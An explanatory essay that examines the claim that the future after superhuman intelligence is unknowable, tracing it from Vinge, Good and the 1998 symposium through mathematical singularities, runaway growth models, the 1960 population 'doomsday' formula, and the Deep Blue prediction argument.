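# Is the Future After Superhuman Intelligence Unpredictable? The Singularity, the "Divide by Zero" Analogy and Their Critics

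## Who claimed that the future after superhuman intelligence is unknowable, and what did they mean?

Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all cognitive work. Some writers on the future of technology hold that nobody can know in advance what will follow once such a mind exists. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, is the person most responsible for that claim. He used the term "technological singularity" for the point at which technology creates superhuman intelligence and older models of the future stop working. Others have compared the situation to dividing by zero, where a formula gives no answer.

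Vinge (1993) set out this idea most fully in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper he presented that March at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He was not the first to use the word "singularity" about human history, and he did not always claim the same thing. At one time he said that the world beyond the singularity would be completely unknowable. At another he said that progress would become harder to understand than it used to be, which could be true even if the first claim is false.

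### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The earliest use of "singularity" that Vinge knew of comes from Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue."

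Ulam's recollection is thin evidence. He summarized the conversation in one undated sentence, in his own words, and did not make clear which of the two friends made the point. He did not mention superhuman intelligence or, strictly, prediction, since human affairs could stop continuing as we know them even if somebody knew quite well what would replace them. Ulam also describes von Neumann as a keen forecaster who was mostly right about the events that led to the Second World War but wrong about the calamity he expected soon after it.

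Vinge saw part of this gap himself. In 1993 he remarked that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he credited von Neumann with the view that technology would advance until the situation became unknowable, which goes further than Ulam's sentence. He said they differed on the cause, which for Vinge was technology creating something smarter than people.

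I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, had already written about that cause. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a passage that Vinge later quoted at length. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this cycle an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

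An intelligence explosion is a claim about what drives progress and how fast it goes, and it doesn't by itself imply anything about what outsiders can foresee. A physicist may likewise expect a chain reaction without being able to follow each atom. Good did decline to guess how later generations of machines would be engineered, but that is much narrower than calling the whole future unknowable. He expected the first machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought his own theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. Ultraintelligent machines would then design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

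### Vinge's claim, from 1982 to 1995

By his own account, Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He argued that if people ever made a human-equivalent intelligence, things would soon be very different, and the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because "the creative impetus would not be from us". In January 1983 he turned this argument into a piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it, he likened the transition to the centre of a black hole and wrote that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding".

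In *Omni*, he drew his evidence from his own field, science fiction. Writers who tried to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future found that they could not. According to the passage in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

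In his much fuller 1993 essay, Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His main argument was an analogy about speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tries out solutions in the world itself. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would make the new era as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules."

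He then returned to the novelists, who more and more "felt an opaque wall across the future". Their most diligent extrapolations ended in something unknowable, and the wall was moving closer. They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now even an empire among the planets seemed to lie beyond the wall. This is some evidence that the future is unknowable, since these people made a living by working out technological futures in detail. But a novel needs characters, motives and daily life concrete enough to carry a plot. A forecast needs far less detail, so the novelists' failure does not establish that forecasting must fail too.

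Vinge himself seems to have thought that the future after the singularity would be very strange and very hard to foresee, but not completely unknowable. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might never reach a single human insight. He wrote that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. He expected superhuman minds to communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech, wondered what would happen once pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and listed human extinction among the possibilities. For what would happen a month or two after the event, he had "only analogies", chiefly the rise of humankind.

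He put it most bluntly two years later, in a *Wired* interview that Elon University keeps in a collection of old predictions. He said the reason for the word "singularity" is that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

### The 1998 symposium

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. To get a better discussion, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 the argument continued publicly on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life. The thirteen included the science-fiction authors Gregory Benford and David Brin, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Michael Nielsen and Hanson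 himself. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were also invited but did not comment.

Many of these critics were friendly and took the subject seriously. Vinge observed that the usual objection in earlier conversations had been that nobody could build a mind equal to a human one. Here the most frequent objection was to the claim that the future would be unknowable. Bostrom, for instance, distinguished three things people meant by "the singularity": the arrival of superintelligence, very rapid progress and unpredictability. He doubted that the last would hold even if the other two did. Hanson rejected Vinge's comparison of people facing posthuman minds with goldfish facing people. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many able people, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying to think past it.

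Vinge opened his replies by restating that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past." He didn't mention the opaque wall here or call anything completely unknowable. In his answer to Hanson, he described the claim that progress would be different in quality, and less knowable, as a "mild form" that he still found very credible.

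Vinge did not give up the stronger version, though. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He wrote that his intuition still led him to support the strong version, but that over the previous five or ten years he had found "a more level-headed view of superhumanity" more and more plausible. The strong claim's best-known advocate was thus relying on an intuition he could not fully defend. He also thought that people ought to speculate about superhumans, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be gradual. He attached to the replies one of his essays, from 1996, about a world of minds that merge and divide. He wrote there that this era is in one sense "beyond human knowing", but he also described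 it in a long paragraph.

During the open discussion, Hanson accepted the restatement and said the refined wording was hard to object to. Vinge had mostly satisfied him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally, even if for some reason Vinge still liked the word. They still disagreed about timing. Hanson argued that most thoughtful people would agree that a further billion years of technology might produce minds and a world that we now find very difficult to envision. Vinge expected superhuman machines within decades and a comparable transformation within a few years after that. Hanson never granted that the future after superhuman intelligence would in fact be unknowable. He pictured our view of it fading gradually into fog.

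### Yudkowsky and the three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the thirteen, was still in his teens. He later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence. In his 1998 comment, he sounded more extreme than Vinge. He answered the question of what life will be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen Buddhist reply that rejects the question. He argued that people who ask how the singularity will alter their world carry over assumptions that come from evolution, everyday physics and human society, and he expected none of these to survive. But he also made some very confident predictions, including that human civilisation would not last and that the singularity would be a good thing.

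Yudkowsky (1998) softened his position almost immediately in *Singularity Analysis*, a response to the symposium, where he offered "a series of educated guesses" about life afterwards. He described two obstacles to understanding, which he called the complexity barrier and the simplicity barrier. The complexity barrier consists of processes too intricate for a human brain to grasp. The simplicity barrier is the loss of the basic assumptions on which people's picture of life rests, so that reasoning by small changes to the present world goes wrong from the start. He wrote that he did not have "the vaguest idea" what superintelligences would want, but that he might bet on their observable behaviour following a few simple rules that anyone could understand.

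In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that people kept combining several different ideas under the name "singularity". He sorted the ideas into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
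| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that technology has improved can improve minds further, in a feedback loop | The loop runs away and quickly produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones, before it reaches physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

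The second school takes its name from the event horizon, the region around a black hole where, in the words of the Long Now Foundation, "light and everything else disappears from our universe", so that an outside observer learns nothing of what lies within. The school's core claim is much weaker than this image suggests. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress for a hundred thousand years, and the school holds that when something else starts producing it, the result will be stranger than most science fiction, in ways that go beyond impressive gadgets. Someone can believe all of that and still think that a few things about the future are foreseeable.

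The claim of absolute unpredictability requires a further premise, that predicting a mind requires matching it, which Yudkowsky illustrated with the chess computer Deep Blue. Vinge's 1993 essay argues from speed and from the analogy with animals, and does not depend on that premise. The phrase "absolutely unpredictable" is also Yudkowsky's, although the *Wired* interview comes close to it. Yudkowsky named Vinge as the advocate of the strong claim, and so attributed to him a sharper argument than Vinge had made in 1993.

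Yudkowsky thought the three core claims support one another but the three strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Such a forecast requires predicting what a superhuman mind will do, which the strong event horizon claim rules out. It also contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion, because progress should outpace Moore's law once research runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

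The essay does not spell out the remaining conflict, which is between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Anyone who says that the feedback loop will quickly produce vast superintelligence before physical limits stop it is predicting something about the period after smarter-than-human minds appear. Someone who believes in the explosion, as Yudkowsky did, therefore has a reason to reject total unpredictability.

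In later work quoted by Yampolskiy (2019) in *Unpredictability of AI*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff say that people cannot predict the exact actions of a smarter agent, but may be able to predict the consequences of running it by inspecting its design. Yampolskiy also quotes the entry on this subject in Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily. The entry rejects the idea that we are "epistemically helpless" about beings smarter than ourselves.

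Even the label has changed in meaning. *Event Horizon Thesis*, by steven0461 on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, defines the thesis as the view that the result of superintelligence will be alien and unpredictable in a way qualitatively different from that of other technologies. It adds that the usual argument for this view does not rule out all predictions. This is much closer to Vinge's 1998 wording than to the strong claim of 2007. General usage has largely dropped the idea of unknowability. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines the singularity by the transformation of society, especially at the point where artificial intelligence outpaces human intelligence, and does not mention prediction.

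### The strong claim and the mild claim

Two theses emerge from this history.

The *strong unknowability claim* is that people of ordinary human intelligence cannot predict anything useful about the world after superhuman intelligence. A prediction is useful if it is informative enough to affect what someone should do now. The claim covers the general outcome and the limits on what could happen, as well as the details. A single useful and well-grounded prediction would refute it.

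The *mild unknowability claim*, in Vinge's 1998 wording, is that progress after superhuman intelligence will be qualitatively less understandable than past progress. Because this is a comparison, it allows for many things that people can foresee, and a critic cannot refute it by listing them. The critic would have to show that future progress will be no harder to understand than past progress, or that the added difficulty differs only in degree from what a medieval farmer would have faced with a steam engine. A defender would need to explain what "qualitatively" adds.

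The strong claim does not strictly imply the mild one, because people often fail to foresee an invention but understand it once somebody explains it. Both claims are about what happens if superhuman intelligence appears, so a person could accept either while expecting it to take five centuries or doubting that an intelligence explosion would follow.

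## What does the comparison with dividing by zero show?

In this comparison, forecasting is like using a formula that takes a date and returns a description of the world at that date. The formula gives an answer, accurate or not, for any date before superhuman intelligence, but it gives none for later dates, just as 1/x has no value when x is zero.

It isn't clear who first compared the singularity to dividing by zero. Vinge traced his own use of "singularity" to general relativity, and through it to mathematical modelling, without mentioning division by zero. The most prominent explicit version comes from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and Google researcher whose books made the singularity widely known. He writes in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that mathematicians use the word for an undefined point in a function, "like when dividing by zero". Similar explanations appear on personal websites.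 Tran uses 1/x as the example in *The Singularity*, and McDonald notes in *The scary, scary singularity* (2026) that a calculator asked to divide by zero returns an error rather than exploding, "a reminder that you've asked a question it can't answer."

These writers use the comparison to introduce the subject, then base their arguments on something else, usually runaway growth. Still, the comparison suggests that the future could be undefined in the way 1/0 is, and the mathematics gives little support for that.

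### Three ways for a function to fail at zero

Division undoes multiplication. Twelve divided by three is four because four times three is twelve. Twelve divided by zero would have to be a number that gives twelve when multiplied by zero, and no such number exists. Zero divided by zero could be any number, because every number gives zero when multiplied by zero. Mathematicians therefore leave both expressions undefined. If they assigned a value to 1/0, zero times that value would have to equal both 1 and 0, which would contradict the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

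The expression 1/0 has no value, so even a superintelligence using the same arithmetic could not find one. The future is different, because the year 2100 will turn out some way whether or not anyone's formula predicts it. Claims that the future is unknowable are therefore about something unknown rather than undefined.

An error at zero also doesn't show how a function behaves near zero. Mathematicians study this by taking limits, which means examining what the function does as x approaches zero. Functions that are all undefined at x = 0 can behave very differently nearby.

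The function sin(x)/x, with x in radians, becomes 0/0 at x = 0. Its value is about 0.9983 at x = 0.1 and 0.99998 at x = 0.01, and it approaches 1 from both sides of zero. This is called a removable singularity, because setting the value at zero to 1 fills the gap and makes the function smooth. If forecasts failed in this way, a forecaster could fill in the forecast for a missing date from the dates on either side of it.

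The function 1/x has a pole at zero, which means that its size grows without limit as x approaches zero. It is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001. But anyone who knows the formula can predict its exact value at any other x, however close to zero and on either side. At x = −0.001, for example, it is −1,000. So 1/x is a poor picture of a future that can't be predicted *past* a certain point. The square root of 1 − x is a better one, because it has no real value for any x greater than 1. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2014), in *What is a singularity?*, calls poles harmless in another respect, which is that they can be removed. Multiplying 1/x by x removes its pole, and a similar step for other poles leaves a function that keeps much of the information in the original.

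The function e^(1/x) behaves far worse near zero, although this shows fully only when x may be a complex number. Complex numbers have a real and an imaginary part, so they fill a plane, and x can approach zero from any direction. As x approaches zero along the positive real numbers, e^(1/x) grows without limit, and is already about 22,000 at x = 0.1. Along the negative real numbers it shrinks toward zero, and is about 0.00005 at x = −0.1. Along the imaginary axis it keeps moving around a circle and never settles on a value. Zero is called an essential singularity of this function. The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that in any disc around such a point, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely many times, with at most one exception.

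For e^(1/x) the exception is zero, and other values are easy to check. The function equals 5, for example, when x = 1/(ln 5 + 2πik), where i is the square root of −1 and k is any whole number. Larger values of k put x closer to zero, and k = 1,000 puts it within 0.0002 of zero. Someone who knows only that x lies within a millionth of zero therefore knows almost nothing about e^(1/x).

Defenders of the strong unknowability claim would need this case, because they have to hold that everything people now know leaves practically every outcome open, and neither a fillable gap nor a pole has that result. But even the essential singularity fits awkwardly. The formula still gives an exact answer everywhere except at zero, so the trouble comes from not knowing x precisely enough. History also runs along a line rather than across a plane, which makes sin(1/x) on the real line a fairer comparison. This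 function too has an essential singularity at zero, and it swings ever faster as x approaches zero, so nobody who knows x only roughly can say what its value will be. Yet the value always stays between −1 and 1. A forecaster in that position would still know the limits despite not knowing the details, whereas the strong claim rules out useful knowledge of either.

Hossenfelder gives an example closer to what forecasters do. As x falls to zero through the positive numbers, e^(−1/x) also falls to zero, and so do its slope and every higher derivative. Suppose a curve is flat at zero for all negative x and follows e^(−1/x) for positive x. The join is perfectly smooth. An observer who comes from the left and measures everything about the curve up to the join finds a flat line, with no sign that it is about to rise. "If you hit that point, you don't know what happens next, basically," she writes.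 She thinks von Neumann had something like this in mind when, in Ulam's recollection, he spoke of an "essential singularity" in history. Her reading rests only on the word "essential", although both men were mathematicians and would have known its technical sense.

The flat curve illustrates well the worry about forecasting from trends, since the past data give no sign of the rise that follows. But only people who extrapolate would miss the rise, because someone who knew what was generating the curve would have predicted it.

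### Black holes

Vinge took the word "singularity" from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Popular writing tends to confuse two different features of a black hole, the singularity and the event horizon. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium, his online book about technology, describes how the singularity "became a black hole, an impenetrable veil hiding our future from us," but a veil is a fair description of an event horizon.

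The event horizon hides its interior from outside observers, but the laws of physics still apply there. According to Hossenfelder, nothing special happens to someone who crosses the horizon, except that there is no way back. Physicists can calculate much about the fall that follows, including that it takes a finite time by the traveller's own watch.

In classical general relativity, the singularity lies at the centre of a black hole, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. The paths of falling objects end there, and the theory can't describe anything further. In a discussion below his blog post *The event horizon's involved, but the singularity is committed*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the theorems that Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved about this as general relativity "predicting its own breakdown". Most physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity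 to describe the centre correctly, rather than concluding that nature breaks down there too. Hossenfelder reports that the singularity is widely believed not to really exist.

Black holes provide a real case of dividing by zero. The standard equations for the simplest black hole contain the factor 1/(1 − R/r), where r is a measure of distance from the centre and R is the value of r at the horizon. When r equals R, the denominator is zero and the factor becomes infinite. This confused physicists until they realised that the problem came from their coordinates, the labels they had given to points in space and time. With better coordinates, the infinity at the horizon disappears. Longitude similarly has no definite value at the North Pole, although nothing strange happens there. But one common measure of a black hole's curvature, 12R²/r⁶, is finite at the horizon and infinite at the centre,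 where r = 0, and no change of coordinates removes that infinity.

So a division by zero may result only from a bad choice of description. Forecasts can have the same problem. In a world where nobody works for money, "What will the average human wage be?" may have no sensible answer, even though "How much energy will civilisation use?" still has one.

Neither the horizon nor the singularity of a black hole gives much support to the strong claim. A horizon prevents observation, but forecasters don't need to observe the future if they have a working theory. Astronomers, for example, predict next century's eclipses from a theory of how the moon and planets move. A singularity is a closer parallel, because general relativity fails there. But that is the failure of one particular theory, and physicists treat it as a reason to look for a better one.

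### What Vinge and Kurzweil meant

Vinge explained the word "singularity" in similar terms in his 1998 replies to commentators. He wrote that the "wall" or "prediction horizon" was part of what he had wanted to convey, by analogy with a place where "a smooth simple model fails and some more complicated description is necessary". He told three of the commentators that he did not mean that anything becomes infinite, and conceded to one of them, Peter McCluskey, that the name's greatest weakness was that it implied this. He rather liked "the transcendence" as a replacement, apart from its religious overtones.

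If there is a wall, thinking about the other side is a waste of time, but if only a simple model has failed, people can still work on a more complicated one. Vinge's explanation therefore fits his mild claim, that progress will become harder to understand. It does not support his strong claim and is hard to reconcile with it, because it implies that a "more complicated description" is possible.

Kurzweil has used the word differently, and his explanation of it has changed. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to an essay by Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that the metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon, which is difficult to see past from outside, and not to a point of infinity. He chose "difficult" over "impossible" because black holes give off a faint radiation that may carry information about what fell in. By 2024 he was deriving the word from the undefined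 point in a function and the infinitely dense centre of a black hole, though he said that it is only a metaphor and that rates of change will not actually become infinite.

In both versions the obstacle is the limited intelligence of people today. Kurzweil expects it to be temporary because he thinks people will merge with AI and improve their own minds fast enough to adapt. He also predicts that the singularity will come around 2045, brought about by layers of artificial neurons connected to the brain. Since he makes such forecasts, he is plainly not relying on the mathematics to show that nothing useful can be foreseen.

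Hossenfelder rejects the comparison altogether, saying that real singularities have "nothing, really" to do with the technological one. She counts about 17 definitions of the technological singularity and finds that none involves a singularity in the mathematical or physical sense. She also sees no reason to believe that predictability will break down in principle within the next few decades.

Hossenfelder is right about the physics, but nothing about technology follows from it. Her disagreement with Vinge is also narrower than it looks, because she objects to the word "singularity", not the idea. She said so in reply to a reader who had defended the word by arguing that a theory of technological progress which runs off to infinity must have broken down. A divergence, she answered, just means "you've left its regime of applicability". Her reply is close to what Vinge had told Broderick sixteen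 years earlier. She also allows that prediction might become impossible in practice, and asks how anyone could predict an artificial intelligence without already having something more powerful. This is a serious argument, but it is about minds and doesn't depend on any comparison with functions or black holes.

A writer can easily slip from one kind of failure to the other. In *Thoughts on Singularities*, Gashler first says that a singularity is a place where models of the universe break down, "not a place where the Universe itself breaks down." He later concludes that all existing models are worthless for predicting what will happen once machines are at least as intelligent as people. Soon afterwards he says it is already certain that humanity's dominance of the planet will end, but if that prediction is justified, at least one model is not worthless.

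### Growth that reaches infinity on a particular date

The mathematics is relevant to technology in one respect. Some simple growth models reach infinity at a definite time, and forecasters have applied such models to population, the economy and machine intelligence.

In ordinary exponential growth, a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size, so it doubles at regular intervals and is finite on every date. If the proportional growth rate also rises with size, the quantity can become infinite in a finite time. Let x grow according to dx/dt = x², starting from x = 1 at time 0. When x is 2 it grows four times as fast as it did at 1, and when x is 10 it grows a hundred times as fast. The solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 1, when the formula divides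 by zero.

In the 1998 symposium, Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, replied that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that such terms are always present. He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that growth runs into glitches and failures of power or support. Adding a resistive term to the example gives, for instance, dx/dt = x² − x³/100. The extra term takes away only 1% of the growth at the start, 10% at x = 10 and half at x = 50, and growth stops at x = 100.

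| Level of x | Time reached without resistance | Time reached with resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 90 | 0.989 | 1.06 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 1.08 |
| Infinity | 1.00 | Never |

At t = 1, when x goes to infinity in the simple model, x in the resisted model has reached about 28 and nothing unusual happens to it. It passes 50 shortly afterwards and levels off just below 100.

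In this example, a forecaster who had data only up to x = 2, with errors of a few per cent, couldn't tell the two models apart or find the ceiling. If the resistive term were x³/1,000,000, the ceiling would be a million instead of a hundred, yet the early history would look almost the same and the takeoff would still come close to t = 1. The forecaster would have good evidence about when the simple trend must break, which is useful, but very little about how high x will go.

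Vinge agreed with Benford that nothing becomes infinite and was curious how the resistive term would appear. He suspected that some barriers people regard as fixed might turn out to be misconceptions. He could agree with Benford without giving up his own argument, because a ceiling of a hundred times the starting level removes the infinity but still lets x grow a hundredfold. If x measures intelligence, the minds at the ceiling may be just as hard to understand as Vinge feared.

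Several authors have proposed what the resistance might be for machine intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Drug companies won more than forty American approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. He notes that even many arguments for an intelligence explosion include falling research productivity in their equations, as David Roodman's 2020 growth model does. Thorstad's evidence concerns how fast machine intelligence would grow, not how predictable the world would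 be if very capable machines arrived anyway.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, examines when models of AI progress reach infinity. In these models, AI capability, A, grows at a rate that depends on A. If the rate is proportional to A raised to any power above 1, capability reaches infinity on a definite date. But growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity, so extremely fast progress doesn't require a point at which the model breaks down. For example, when the rate is A multiplied by the logarithm of A, the exponent grows exponentially. Starting from A = 2, capability passes a million at about t = 3 and has 45 digits by t = 5, but it is still finite on every date after that.

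The paper also highlights the generation time, which is the time an AI system takes to produce its improved successor. If the first round takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. But if every round takes at least a day, only a finite number can happen before any given date, however large each improvement is. A real feedback loop presumably has some shortest possible round, in which case the infinity in the equation will not occur in the world.

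*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that probably no one working on these models expects a real infinity. It treats the date when a model reaches infinity as a sign that some factor missing from the model must take over before then. Until that factor takes over, the model could be accurate across a huge range of capability, even if it fails at the end.

### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

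The date given by one well-known model of this kind has now arrived. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science*, fitted a growth curve to the human population and found that the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American scientist at the University of Illinois, and IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports that the date was his birthday.

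Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because its members compete for food and space. This gives an S-shaped curve that levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that humans might be different. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could be better at mastering its environment, and each member might then contribute more to growth. They made the growth rate per person rise slowly with the number of people. To test this they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

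N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is nearly x = 1/(1 − t) in different units. The formula fitted two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of about 7%. According to the paper, Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years.

It is easy to work out what the formula gives for later years and compare the results with rounded estimates of the real population.

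| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

The forecast did well for more than thirty years after publication. The mathematician Brad Willms, in an abstract titled *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, observes that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was ahead of schedule. A historian cited by IBTimes UK puts the point at which it fell below the forecast at around 1993. It fell behind because the rate of population growth, which peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, then declined as people chose to have fewer children. By 2020 the formula's prediction was more than three times too high.

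The paper's subtitle made the infinity conditional on the population growing as it had for the previous two millennia. The authors gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. They also argued that societies could hold the population steady by bringing the average family down to a little over two children, though they thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to establish any means of control. Birth rates have since fallen a long way without the kind of worldwide scheme they imagined.

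The economy followed a similar path. McDonald gives rough figures for how long world output took to double: about 210 years starting in 1600, and about 15 years for the doubling that ended in the mid-1960s. If doubling times had kept shrinking that way, output would have become infinite early in this century. Instead, the doubling time rose to about 20 years. He argues that more people had meant more ideas, and more ideas had allowed more people, until falling birth rates weakened the loop. He worries that AI could restart it, because companies can add artificial researchers much faster than parents can raise human ones.

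Thorstad uses the population curve to warn against projecting accelerating growth into the future, and it is a good example. A formula can fit two thousand years of data, keep working for another thirty, and then fail completely. This is a problem for people who expect an intelligence explosion because they have extrapolated a curve.

The doomsday formula is also a problem for anyone who infers an unknowable future from a curve that goes to infinity. It has had no real-valued answer since 13 November 2026, because 2026.87 − t is now negative and a negative number raised to the power 0.99 is not a real number. Here, unusually, the comparison with an undefined expression is exact, yet demographers still make projections. Cuthbertson (2026), in *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today. Here's why*, reports that the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in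 2084 and then decline. That projection may be wrong, but it is informative enough to plan by, and it covers decades for which the older formula gives no population figure.

The formula also fails when extended into the past. Von Foerster and colleagues tried this for fun and got a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Nobody takes this to show that prehistory is unknowable. They reasonably explained that their assumption about communication doesn't hold that far back.

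### Whether a failed model means an unknowable world

A model's failure to give an answer is evidence about that model. To conclude that the world is unknowable, someone would have to show that every other useful model people could build would fail too. A division by zero in one formula can't show this.

The population case doesn't show that the future after superhuman intelligence is predictable, either. Demographers had a better model because births and deaths are easy to count, and because the growth curve was broken by a change in ordinary human behaviour, which other humans could study as it happened. Vinge was concerned about a change in who, or what, makes the decisions. If superhuman minds drive events, a forecaster who discards a broken growth curve still needs some account of what those minds will do. The usual reason for thinking that no such account is possible is that people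 cannot predict a mind more intelligent than their own.

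## Must one be as intelligent as a mind to predict it?

Vinge met this question early, as a fiction writer, when he tried to write something like the story of the first human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with Vinge's account of the episode. Such a story is hard to write because the author has to work out what the character would think of, and an author who could do that reliably would be as intelligent as the character.

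The main argument for the strong unknowability claim applies the same reasoning to chess. Its usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by 3.5 points to 2.5 according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose you could always predict which move Deep Blue would make.
2. Then in any position you could ask yourself what Deep Blue would play, and play that.
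3. You would therefore be at least as good at chess as Deep Blue.
4. You are not as good at chess as Deep Blue.
5. So you cannot always predict Deep Blue's moves.

The premises imply only that your predictions will sometimes fail. Someone who guessed Deep Blue's move correctly 19 times out of 20 would have about a 13% chance of getting through a 40-move game without a mistake, and one mistake can lose a game. Such a person could predict Deep Blue very well and still be a much weaker player. Some moves are also easy to predict. If a check leaves Deep Blue with one legal reply, a beginner who knows the rules can name it.

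The online discussion *more on predicting agents* gives a mathematical example of this. Suppose an agent's actions follow a cubic curve, and a predictor can only fit a straight line to what the agent has done so far. The predictor can't get every action right, but a straight line can cross a cubic at three points, so the predictor may get three actions exactly right and many others roughly right.

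The chess argument about Deep Blue doesn't show that nothing can be predicted. That conclusion requires two claims that the argument doesn't establish: that predictions fail every time, and that people who can't predict a mind's actions can't predict the results of those actions either.

### What counts as predicting

A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that people could in theory work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper, and so predict every move. This is true, but it would take far too long. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second. A person who checked one position every second, without sleeping, would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

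Someone who owned a second Deep Blue could predict the first one much faster. The owner and the machine together would play as well as Deep Blue, so the argument still holds if "you" includes your equipment. To predict a superhuman mind this way, the equipment would have to do the same thinking. Running the prediction would therefore already create superhuman intelligence, so nobody could use this method to see past its arrival.

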